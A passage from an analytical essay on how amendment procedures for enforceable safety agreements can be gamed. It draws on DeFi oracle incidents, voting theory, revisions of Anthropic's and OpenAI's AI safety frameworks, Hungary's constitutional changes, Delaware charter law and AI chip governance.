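Requiring that the model only grow would allow these corrections but block others. Modellers who follow the advice to include too much at first will mostly remove things as they learn more. For example, research might show that a suspicious sequence is harmless and useful in a vaccine. An honest correction and a disguised weakening can look the same, since both remove situations and let more systems pass. They differ in whether the removed situations can really occur, which a proof inside the model cannot determine.

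### Putting every input under the amendment procedure

The most direct remedy is to require the same signatures and delay for changing any input as for changing the rule. This prevents people from using an input to get around the amendment procedure, but it also slows corrections. At Moonwell, people noticed the faulty price within four minutes, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, but correcting it took a five-day vote and timelock. Compound needed its usual week to restore the old feed. Prices also change every few seconds, so nobody could vote on each one.

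Members under pressure to act quickly may move an input outside the amendment procedure. After the Kelp DAO theft in April 2026, Compound's members voted 737,780 to none to let a multisignature group limit or fix the price of Kelp's token in two markets, with no waiting period. Compound's *Update rsETH Price Feeds on WETH and wstETH Markets (Mainnet)* (2026) describes this as a temporary defence for when the ordinary price is unreliable. The group could respond quickly to another theft, but if it set the price far too high, people could borrow against nearly worthless collateral.

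A compromise is to approve a range of values in advance and prove that the system is safe for all of them. By the set argument, updates within the range cannot invalidate the proof. For the press, the parties could approve stopping times of up to 0.7 seconds and place the light curtain 1.32 metres away. Engineers could then update the measured time without a vote, but the layout would use 0.32 metres more floor space than a press with good brakes needs.

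The proof has to cover combinations of values as well as each value separately. In March 2026 an automated program updated the figures that Aave used to price wstETH, a form of Lido's staking token. *Post-Mortem* (2026), by LlamaRisk, one of Aave's risk advisers, explains that a safety limit allowed one figure to rise by at most 3 percent every three days. The program changed the date that went with this figure, but the limit kept the figure from reaching the value for that date, so the price was about 2.85 percent too low. According to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026), 34 accounts wrongly lost collateral.

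Before members delegate such a power, LlamaRisk recommends asking what would happen if the program submitted the most extreme values its limits allow. It also wants to co-sign updates, because outsiders cannot inspect the program's code. *Post-Mortem*, a reply from Chaos Labs, which ran the program, accepts responsibility but points out that the company's systems had made thousands of updates without incident. That record is reassuring about ordinary values but provides little evidence of what would happen with extreme ones.

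### Evidence for removing a situation

The parties could instead allow anyone to add situations to the model but require evidence for removing them. Suppose a manufacturer wants to lower the assumed walking speed to 1.0 metres per second, claiming that fewer than one approach in 10,000 is faster. To support that claim with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 30,000 independent observations, all at or below that speed. The claim would probably fail, because people often walk through factories faster than that.

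For the DNA machine, such evidence would be much harder to get. Nobody can release 30,000 possible pathogens to see how many cause an epidemic, so reviewers would have to rely on laboratory tests and expert judgement. A proposer might also collect evidence under favourable conditions, such as by observing workers who know that someone is timing them. Publishing the assumptions would help because regulators and the public could then challenge them, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. But strict standards of proof would keep some useful vaccines off the market for years while researchers collected data.

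Evidence can still arrive after the change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system while it runs and disabling it if events contradict the model. If a sensor recorded someone walking at 1.3 metres per second, the model's limit of 1.0 on walking speed would be proved wrong, and the press could stop until engineers had corrected the limit. Stopping is not always safe. A self-driving car at speed needs a backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions and can bring the car to a safe state. Monitoring is also of little use if the first event to contradict the model is the disaster itself, as it might be with a pathogen.

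### Testing cases with known answers

A check that takes less work is to keep a library of designs that must fail. For the press, one entry would be a light curtain 0.7 metres away and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds. If that design passes after a change, the parties know that someone has weakened the definition, the model or the verifier, without having to find out which. Running a similar library of actions that must succeed, such as a withdrawal from each of Compound's existing markets, would have revealed the 2022 fault before the vote.

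The library catches only problems that its writers anticipated. OpenZeppelin (2020) found that an earlier version of Compound's price function failed outright when it had no price for a market, instead of returning zero as specified. A test for a missing price would not have caught the 2022 freeze, which had a different trigger. A proposer who can read the library could also write a definition that handles every listed case correctly and is permissive everywhere else. Keeping some cases secret makes this harder, but the other parties then have to trust whoever holds them.

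Some entries in the library will turn out to be wrong, for example if researchers show that a forbidden sequence is harmless, so the parties need a way to remove them. A proposer could use the same procedure to remove an entry that would block a weakening of the rule. Deleting an entry should therefore require at least as many signatures as weakening the rule.

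## Weakening rules through many small amendments

A proposer who cannot get twenty forbidden designs removed from such a library in one vote might still get one removed each month. Numerical limits can be weakened the same way. Suppose the limit on the DNA machine's annual risk starts at one in a million, and the parties pass twenty amendments that each raise it by 10 percent. The limit is then about 6.7 times as high (1.1²⁰), or one in 149,000. Parties who would have rejected that increase as a single proposal may accept each 10 percent step.

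Expert reviewers are scarce, so a procedure may reserve full review for large changes. If full review starts at changes of 25 percent, twenty smaller amendments can all avoid it. A cap on each change does not limit the total either. At Aave, a safety limit let a figure rise by 3 percent every three days, which would compound to about 36-fold growth over a year.

Reviewing every amendment would still not be enough if reviewers compared each one only with the rules then in force. The twentieth amendment would look like another 10 percent increase, although it would add six times as much risk as the first. A comparison with the original limit would show that the permitted risk had more than doubled by the eighth amendment. The accident record would not reveal the change, because the machine would probably run for centuries without a disaster under either the first limit or the last.

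The philosopher Warren Quinn described a version with one chooser in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, numbered from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. Every step seems worth taking, yet he ends up in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there.

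### Choosing the order of votes

With several approvers, a series of amendments can leave everyone worse off even if each approver understands every change perfectly. Suppose three states decide by majority, and each amendment permits something that benefits two of them at the third's expense:

| Amendment | State A | State B | State C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 2–1 |
| 2 | −3 | +1 | +1 | 2–1 |
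| 3 | +1 | −3 | +1 | 2–1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

In a direct vote between the original rules and the final ones, all three states would choose the original. Whoever sets the agenda only has to avoid holding that vote. Foresight alone doesn't help the states, because two of them gain from each amendment whether or not the other two amendments pass. The states would have to agree to reject all three amendments, and each pair would be tempted to break the agreement.

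Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976) that majority rule is generally open to manipulation through a series of amendments. In his model, each set of rules is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, such as how much risk a machine may run and how much its operators must disclose. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Unless the favourite points are so symmetrical that some option never loses a vote, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, including one that every voter dislikes.

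With three voters, the agenda setter can reflect the current rules across the line through two voters' favourite points. The mirror image is exactly as far from each of those points as the current rules are, so both voters will accept a point slightly closer to the line, even if it is much worse for the third voter. By repeating this with different pairs, the agenda setter can move the rules further and further from all three voters' favourite points.

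McKelvey assumed that voters judge each proposal as it comes. Strategic voters could block some of these paths, and a higher threshold also makes them harder to construct. Suppose eight of nine approvers must sign, and the nine take turns as the loser. All nine end up worse off only if each amendment harms the loser more than eight times as much as it benefits each winner. Under unanimity the method fails, provided that every approver can tell when a step harms them, which the man in Quinn's example could not do.

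### Anthropic's nine versions

The closest record of repeated amendment for AI is in the safety frameworks that developers publish. These describe dangerous capabilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the company plans for each. Employees enforce them rather than machines, and the company can rewrite them, so they show how a developer revises its own rules rather than how someone captures a shared agreement.

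The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The main changes after the first version were:

| Version | Loosened | Tightened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed margin between test results and danger thresholds | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests; nobody could calculate a precise margin |
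| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping states build weapons | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied commitment to pause; strongest security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular Risk Reports; published safety goals | A company that paused alone could fall behind less careful rivals |
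| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Unclear: redefined thresholds for AI research and novel weapons | An oversight trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers | Clearer wording and a closer match to the threats |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted Risk Reports | Duty to disclose redactions | The threshold was hard to define; some information was too sensitive |

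Anthropic loosened some rules after failing to meet them. In its review of the first year, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the promised margin. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the margin. Anthropic considered the lapses to pose minimal risk, and a three-day delay is reasonable if it produces better tests. But a company will seldom be in breach of its rules if it relaxes them after missing them.

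*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research institute GovAI, traces how the exception for competition grew in stages. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, the more demanding safeguards became recommendations, which Anthropic promises to follow only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead.

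Williams and Freund say they are less worried than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because it had always been conditional. That is a fair point relative to version 2.2, but the change from the first version, whose exception was for emergencies, is much larger.

Anthropic's records lead readers to compare each version of its policy with the previous one. The amendment clause commits Anthropic to logging differences from the "prior draft", and the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the last report. Anthropic's website has marked-up comparisons for four updates but lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would admittedly be hard to read.

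### A threshold that moved before Anthropic reached it

The threshold for AI research shows both drift and its limits. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into a lower level, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher level, for one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not reached the lower level but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level, along with the attached commitment to make an affirmative case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned models.

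Anthropic then revised the remaining threshold twice. Version 3.1 specified that AI must double the rate of progress in capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors offset the gain, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend would not indicate. The definition is sensible for that purpose, but it also means the threshold is met later, once AI's contribution outweighs everything slowing research down.

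In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He wanted companies to honour thresholds even then. The events of November 2026 only partly match his prediction. METR, an outside evaluator with access to confidential data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Five days later, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day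 before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain of this.

The amendments did not stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met, and they may have made the declaration easier. Williams and Freund report the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare thresholds, because each could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic is now more candid, but crossing the threshold commits it to much less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and externally reviewed reports, but it promises to delay models only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

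Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticized version 3 for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying a model and supporting California's AI safety law. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they don't bind the company in future. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other developers will copy the looser commitments but not the new reports.

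### OpenAI's single large revision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed in fewer, larger steps. OpenAI called the first version, a beta dated 18 December 2023, a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Under the revision, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. It also moved the risk of political manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service. The company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It would therefore not track a serious danger that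 nobody can yet measure.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and had strengthened the requirements for sufficiently reducing them. These changes are compatible because a framework can set stricter requirements while covering fewer risks.

The clause about rivals can also gradually loosen risk limits across an industry. Suppose each of five developers may accept 10 percent more risk than the riskiest model already on the market. If each uses the allowance once, in turn, the permitted risk rises by 61 percent, even though no developer has amended its framework.

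### Duties to publish and justify changes

Laws can force developers to disclose such changes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

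Publishing changes helps when readers respond. After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company revised both within six weeks. But under SB 53, a developer doesn't need anyone's approval to make a change. A developer could also argue that each of twenty small changes is immaterial, and could justify a change solely by comparing it with the previous version.

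A company can also keep its legal commitments and its voluntary ones in separate documents. Anthropic has a compliance framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) introduced one in May, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. If the duty to justify changes covers only the compliance document, a developer could loosen its more ambitious voluntary promises without having to explain why. Calvin objected that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

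### Budgets, comparisons and bundles

A cumulative budget is the direct equivalent of Quinn's stopping point. The parties to the DNA machine could let ordinary amendments raise the risk to at most 25 percent above the original limit, no matter how many amendments they made. Two increases of 10 percent would bring the total to 21 percent, and a third would exceed the budget and need full review.

A proposer might get round the budget by earning credit for restrictions. For example, forbidding sequences that nobody orders might lower the estimated risk by 20 percent on paper and make room for two more increases. The parties could refuse to give credit for restrictions, but honest corrections would then use up the budget too, and eventually every minor repair would need full review. A proposer could also redefine a term so that an increase did not register, or ask for a new baseline. Resetting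 the baseline should therefore need at least as many signatures as an amendment that uses the whole budget.

Many safety rules have no single risk figure. The parties could instead count the test cases that the current rules (R′) allow but the original rules (R) forbade, which belong to B(R′) \ B(R). If each amendment newly permitted 40 different cases, a limit of 100 would block the third amendment. But the count treats all cases alike, so a proposer could stay within the limit and still permit the few most dangerous ones.

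A periodic vote between the current rules and the original would expose the cycle in the three-state example, where all three states would choose to go back. But in practice the current rules will also contain useful repairs. Returning to Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, would restore the narrower emergency exception but remove the Risk Reports and the threshold for AI research. An agenda setter could exploit this by pairing every weakening with a repair that nobody wanted to lose. The parties could vote on a third option, the original rules plus the repairs, but whoever drew up the list of repairs would have a good deal of power. Delay also helps the agenda setter, because laboratories and companies will depend on the newer permissions by the time of the vote.

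Bundling related amendments into one vote would also defeat the three-state cycle, since all three states would reject the package. However, it would let a proposer attach an unpopular weakening to an urgent repair. The approvers could guard against both tricks by voting on each part separately, then voting on the parts that passed as a package, and adopting nothing unless the package passes. In the three-state example, each part would win 2–1 and the package would lose 3–0. An unpopular weakening would fail its separate vote, and the repair could go ahead without it. The double vote takes longer, and it works only if someone other than the proposer decides which amendments belong together, because the proposer could otherwise put them forward a year apart.

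## Changing the rule for making changes

Budgets, delays and signing thresholds are rules too, so someone whose change they block may be able to amend them first. Suppose eight of nine approvers must sign any weakening of the DNA machine's specification, but any five can amend the procedure. Five approvers who want a weaker rule can first lower the requirement from eight signatures to five, then pass the weakening. Both votes follow the rules in force at the time. The other four approvers could have blocked the weakening under the old requirement, but they didn't have enough votes to keep that requirement in place.

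A rule is only as well protected as the smallest number in this chain:

min(*k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃, …)

where *k*₁ signatures can change the rule, *k*₂ can change *k*₁, *k*₃ can change *k*₂, and so on. In the example, raising the first number from eight to nine would achieve nothing, because five approvers could still lower it.

The first step can also be to shorten the delay before changes take effect, so that nobody has time to react to the second step, or to change the approvers. Suppose seven of nine approvers must sign and an attacker controls three. If the attacker gets four friendly approvers added while the requirement stays at seven, it has the signatures it needs.

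### Hungary's four-fifths clause

Two thirds of the members of Hungary's parliament could amend the constitution, without a referendum or a second vote. In 1995 a coalition with enough seats to do so added Article 24(5), which required four fifths of the members to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. The clause stayed in the constitution after talks between the parties collapsed in 1997.

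In April 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won 263 of the 386 seats with 53 percent of the vote. They needed 258 votes to amend the constitution and would have needed 309 under Article 24(5). According to *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* (Kovács and Tóth, 2011), parliament repealed Article 24(5) by a two-thirds majority on 5 July. A new constitution followed in April 2011. Scheppele told a US government commission that only the governing bloc had voted for it (*Testimony*, 2013). The government claimed a mandate for major changes, but Scheppele pointed out that Fidesz had not campaigned on replacing the constitution.

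Andrew Arato of the New School argued on the blog I-CONnect that the repeal was invalid. He conceded that Article 24(5) did not mention its own repeal, but thought it must implicitly cover repeal, since a four-fifths rule would be meaningless if two thirds could remove it. Parliament had meant the clause to expire but by mistake put the expiry provision only in accompanying legislation, which complicates his case. Arato replied that Fidesz had treated the clause as valid by repealing it instead of ignoring it. Hungary's Constitutional Court was unlikely to settle the matter, because it had already declared that it could not review constitutional amendments.

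A commenter on Arato's post, writing about the US constitution, argued that a removable safeguard can still matter, because lawmakers have to vote openly to remove it and the public gets time to object. Arato answered that a legislature could remove the safeguard and make the change it blocked in a single package.

Whether a package works in code depends on when the contract checks it. Suppose a proposal's first function call lowers the threshold and its second weakens a rule. If the contract checks each call as it runs, the second call needs to meet only the lower threshold. If the contract checks both calls before running either, the second call fails. A designer could also make every procedural change wait out the full delay before it applied to other proposals, giving the public the time the commenter had in mind.

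Fidesz also changed who could review its amendments. Before 2010, a nominee to the Constitutional Court needed the approval of most parliamentary parties and then a two-thirds vote. Fidesz dropped the requirement for approval by most parties and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Scheppele reported that the governing bloc had chosen nine of the 15 within three years. In March 2013, a further amendment barred the court from judging whether amendments conflicted with constitutional principles.

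Article 24(5) might not have prevented much of this even if it had also applied to its own amendment. It covered only the preparation of a new constitution, and the government could have rewritten the old one clause by clause with two thirds of the votes. By Scheppele's count, the government amended the old constitution 12 times in its first year.

### Delaware's matching lock

Company law in the US state of Delaware closes the gap that Article 24(5) left open. A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, can require more votes for certain decisions than the law does. Section 242(b)(4), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, requires the same greater vote to alter or repeal such a clause. If a charter requires 80 percent of the vote for a merger, holders of 60 percent cannot first repeal that clause. Under a similar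 law in Hungary, Fidesz and its ally would have been 46 votes short.

The Delaware lock comes from outside the company, so shareholders cannot vote it away. They rely on the state legislature to keep it.

The subsection does not require a supermajority vote to adopt a supermajority clause. A board and a bare majority of the shares could therefore adopt an 80 percent requirement that the next majority could not remove. Hungary's governing bloc similarly used its temporary strength to raise the vote needed to elect the chief prosecutor from a simple majority to two thirds and to lengthen the term from six years to nine. Kovács and Tóth point out that the incumbent would stay in office if a later parliament could not reach two thirds for a successor. An agreement could prevent this by requiring at least the same share of votes to adopt a threshold as to meet it.

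### Can a rule authorize its own replacement?

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that a rule for making amendments cannot validly amend itself. Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, sets out the argument roughly as follows, here with thresholds from the DNA machine:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if it meets condition K₁, the consent of eight approvers.
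2. The proposed new amendment clause has met K₁.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if it meets condition K₂, the consent of five approvers.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, because an amendment with six signatures is valid under only one of them. A logically valid argument cannot lead from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts one of them. If a law is valid only when such an argument derives it from earlier law, the new clause never becomes law. An amendment clause with no clause above it could then never change.

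One objection is that the two clauses are in force at different times. Suber replies on Ross's behalf that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the argument that transfers the authority has to contain both. According to Suber, Ross's own solution was an "invisible, immutable amendment clause" above the written one.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power to make law. A parliament with continuing power can make any law at any time, except one that permanently limits its own power. A parliament with self-embracing power can make even that law, which lets today's majority bind future ones but ends the parliament's unlimited power.

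Suber thinks this distinction does not remove the paradox, but that the paradox has no legal effect because law is whatever people accept as law. He found that 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses and that no court had struck down any of these changes. This is good evidence about legal practice, but it doesn't settle cases like Hungary's, where people disagree about what to accept.

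A smart contract compares the number of signatures with a stored number and, if there are enough, runs the change, which may overwrite the stored number. The next proposal needs only the new number of signatures. Because the contract does not derive one rule from another, Ross's contradiction does not arise, and the objection about time is sufficient. But Arato's argument also loses its force. A judge could decide that a four-fifths rule implicitly covers its own repeal, while a contract applies the rule to its repeal only if a programmer has written that check.

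Hart's distinction becomes a design choice. If members can set the amendment threshold to any value, they can set it too high for anyone to reach and so end their own power to amend. Code that allows only values between five and eight of nine prevents this.

It still matters whether people outside the contract accept its result. A blockchain's operators can adopt software that overrides that result, as Sui's validators did to recover the money stolen from Cetus.

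### Higher tiers and unamendable clauses

Delaware sets the same threshold for changing a rule and for changing the provision that protects it. That works for a single rule, but an agreement usually has several thresholds. With nine approvers, the parties might require five signatures for ordinary corrections, seven for changes that weaken the agreement, and eight for changes to the thresholds, the delays or the list of approvers. The eight-signature requirement must also apply to changes to itself, or a smaller group could repeal it first. Arato recommends saying so explicitly and cites a three-quarters rule in South Africa's constitution as an example.

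The higher tier prevents seven approvers from lowering the requirement for weakening rules from seven to five, which they might want to do if they expected to lose two of the seven. It does not make any single rule harder to weaken, because seven approvers could still weaken that rule directly.

The higher tier also makes deadlock more likely. Most procedural changes can wait, but replacing lost keys is a serious exception. If two approvers lost their keys for good, the other seven could never replace them. The parties could let fewer approvers replace a lost key, but an attacker could then declare an opponent's key lost and replace it with an ally's.

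The parties could also forbid some changes altogether. Suber gives the wording "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended" in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. Without the words "nor this sentence", someone could delete the sentence and then amend the rule. Ross regarded self-reference as meaningless, which would make such a clause void. Hart replied that a sentence can refer to itself meaningfully if it also refers to something else, as this one does to R.

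A programmer can get the same effect by leaving out any function that changes R. The parties then cannot correct R either, and R could still weaken if someone changed the definitions or world model it relies on.

### When the container is replaceable

Programmers often fix only a limit and let voters choose values within it. The contract that imposes Compound's wait has a two-day minimum written into its code. Members can vote for a longer wait, but they cannot set one below two days in that contract.

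Members can, however, replace the contract. The timelock is the administrator of Compound's lending contracts, and it can transfer that role to a successor. Members could vote to appoint a new timelock with no minimum delay. That change would still have to wait two days, but later ones could take effect immediately. The fixed limit therefore gives users one last chance to leave, provided they recognize that replacing the timelock is the danger and don't wait for a change that obviously harms them.

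A similar replacement happened at The Trade Desk, an American company. Its charter required two thirds of the votes to change certain articles, including the one containing this requirement. In 2024 the board proposed converting the company from a Delaware corporation to a Nevada one, with a new charter that conflicted with some of the protected articles. Delaware law required only a simple majority for this, and the chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49 percent of the votes.

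A shareholder, Stephen Gunderson, sued to enforce the two-thirds requirement. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.*, Judge Fioravanti (2024) ruled that the requirement did not apply, because it governed amendments and a conversion is a separate legal act. Gunderson had conceded that a merger would also have avoided the requirement. According to the law firm Morris James, nobody appealed and the company moved to Nevada. The ruling addressed only the number of votes needed, not whether the move was fair to the other shareholders.

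This route became practical in 2022, when the legislature reduced the approval needed for a conversion from all shareholders, including holders of non-voting shares, to a majority. The legislature also made older charter clauses that restricted mergers apply to conversions, but The Trade Desk's clause did not mention mergers. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules No Supermajority for Nevada Reincorporation* (2024) advises that a charter's supermajority requirement covers conversions, mergers or consolidations only if the charter explicitly names them.

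For Compound, the equivalent would be to put the minimum delay in the lending contracts themselves, so that they rejected instructions from any administrator that had not waited two days. This works only if nobody can replace the lending contracts' code. If someone can, the delay has to go into whatever controls the replacement, and if that can also be changed, into whatever controls that, until it reaches a part that nobody can change.

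The old timelock could instead accept only a successor with the same minimum delay. Reading the delay from the successor would not be enough, since a malicious contract could report two days and then execute changes after a minute. The old timelock could check a hash of the successor's code against a list of approved versions, but this would rule out new designs. Alternatively, it could require a proof of how the successor behaves.

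### Rules about future rules for AI chips

A proof requirement of this kind restricts what later rules may contain. Aarne and Petrie consider such restrictions for AI chips. If today's ruleset could prevent abusive rulesets in future, states might accept a system in which others can outvote them. But the restrictions would be hard to implement, and the ones states would most want are hard to define. They give the example of a ban on future rules that favour or disadvantage particular states.

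A ban on rules that name a state would block almost nothing, because a rule could disadvantage a state without naming it, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly there. To detect such a rule, the guarantee processor would need data on who owned which chips and what they used them for. It would also need a standard for how unequal the effects could be, because almost any safety rule burdens some states more than others, and a ban on all unequal effects would block nearly everything.

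A ratchet, which lets rules change in only one direction, is easier to define. Aarne and Petrie discuss one under which rules can only become more permissive. In the earlier notation, every new ruleset R′ must satisfy B(R) ⊆ B(R′). They point out that the chip needs no special check for this, because owners who can decline updates will install only those that give them more options. Owners would then be safe from later rules that, for instance, made their chips report to an outside party.

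Such a ratchet suits chip owners better than people at risk from AI, since each added permission weakens the rules. The approvers could not add a restriction in response to new evidence of danger, or force owners to install a security repair. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the ratchet makes sense mainly if the first ruleset is very strict. After a major AI accident, for example, states might ban all computations above a moderate size, then permit particular kinds as they learned which were safe. Even then, more efficient algorithms could eventually make computations below the size limit dangerous, and the approvers could not lower the limit.

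The opposite ratchet, B(R′) ⊆ B(R), would keep the rules from being weakened by allowing only restrictions. But each mistaken restriction would be permanent, and the chips could end up permitting very little. The parties could apply this ratchet to a few rules, such as a ban on helping to make pathogens, and use ordinary thresholds for the rest.

Thousands of chips will not all install an update at the same moment, so the old and new amendment procedures will overlap. Suber could set this complication aside for law, since he grants in *Section 10* of his book that an old amendment clause can end at the moment its successor begins. If an update replaces a corrupt approver, chips that have not yet installed it will still accept the old approver's signature. Owners could deliberately delay installation, or claim that chips had been lost in transit and run them under the old procedure in a secret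 data centre.

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a separate guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research. Such a processor could stop an approver from secretly prolonging old rules after agreeing to new ones. It would not help if the approver had removed its key from the device, and chips that had missed the update could not detect that the key was no longer valid.

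## What company takeover defences teach

Company shares usually carry votes, and someone who buys enough shares can replace the directors and rewrite the company's rules. DAOs copied this arrangement when they made governance tokens tradable. By then, directors had been fighting unwanted buyers for decades, and their defences have produced many court rulings and economic studies.

### Diluting the buyer

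A poison pill gives every shareholder except the buyer the right to purchase new shares cheaply once the buyer passes a set share of the company, often between 10 and 20 percent. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each, and a buyer reaches the threshold of 20 percent. The pill lets each other shareholder buy two new shares at $5 for every share they own. If they all do so, they pay the company $800 million for 160 million new shares:

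| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence | 100 million | 260 million |
| Value of the company | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Value of each share | $10 | $6.92 |
| Buyer's share of the votes | 20% | 7.7% |
| Value of the buyer's stake | $200 million | $138.5 million |

The buyer's loss of $61.5 million goes to the other shareholders. Buyers therefore nearly always stop below the threshold and negotiate with the board, which can cancel the rights. One exception was the software company Trilogy, which deliberately crossed a 4.99 percent threshold at its rival Selectica in 2008. The dilution cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7 percent to 3.3 percent.

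A DAO's contract could likewise create new tokens for everyone else when one address passes a threshold. But a poison pill depends on identifying each token's owner, and a blockchain records only the address that holds it. The group that attacked Compound in 2024 spread its tokens over 29 addresses, each holding about 0.2 percent of all COMP on average. An address that passed the threshold might belong to an exchange holding tokens for a million customers, and the pill would dilute them all.

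American securities law helps companies by requiring any person or group that passes 5 percent of a listed company's shares to identify itself within five business days. But a group is hard to define. In 2021 a Delaware court struck down a poison pill at the pipeline company Williams, partly because its definition of shareholders acting together was so broad that it could have included people who merely talked to one another. An AI agreement among firms would face the same difficulty if one signatory secretly bought control of another.

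### Making the buyer wait

Since the board can cancel a pill, a buyer can try to replace the board. A staggered board slows this down. Its directors serve three-year terms, with a third of the seats up for election each year, so a buyer must win two annual elections to get a majority.

Air Products, a gas supplier, tried this at its competitor Airgas. In September 2010 it won three seats on Airgas's board and persuaded shareholders to pass a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting forward to January. The bylaw would have shortened the wait for the next board election, much as an attacker might first vote to reduce a timelock. Delaware's Supreme Court struck it down because it cut the remaining directors' terms short, and Airgas's charter required 67 percent of all votes to do that. Air Products gave up in February 2011, after another court let Airgas keep its poison pill.

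In a machine-enforced agreement, approvers' terms could end at different times. Arbitrum elects six of its 12 Security Council members every six months, and nine must sign an emergency action, so a buyer who won all six seats in one election would still need three more signatures. But the buyer could already block every action, since any four members can do that.

Steem had no such wait. If holders could have replaced only seven of the 21 witnesses each month, Justin Sun's side would have needed three elections to get the 17 approvals for a rule change, and two of the exchanges backing him withdrew their votes after a day. But staggering protects whoever is in office, so it would also have slowed any later attempt by the community to vote out Sun's witnesses. It is a poor fit for stolen keys too, because removing the thief would have to wait for an election.

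### Supermajorities and unequal votes

Company charters can require a larger majority for decisions such as mergers, and Delaware law prevents a smaller majority from repealing such a clause. A contract can easily copy the threshold, but how much protection it gives depends on turnout. Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens and holders usually vote 5 million of them. An attacker opposed by all the usual voters needs just over 5 million tokens for a simple majority and 20 million to reach 80 percent of the votes cast. If the rule required 80 percent of all tokens, turnout would be too low for any ordinary proposal to pass.

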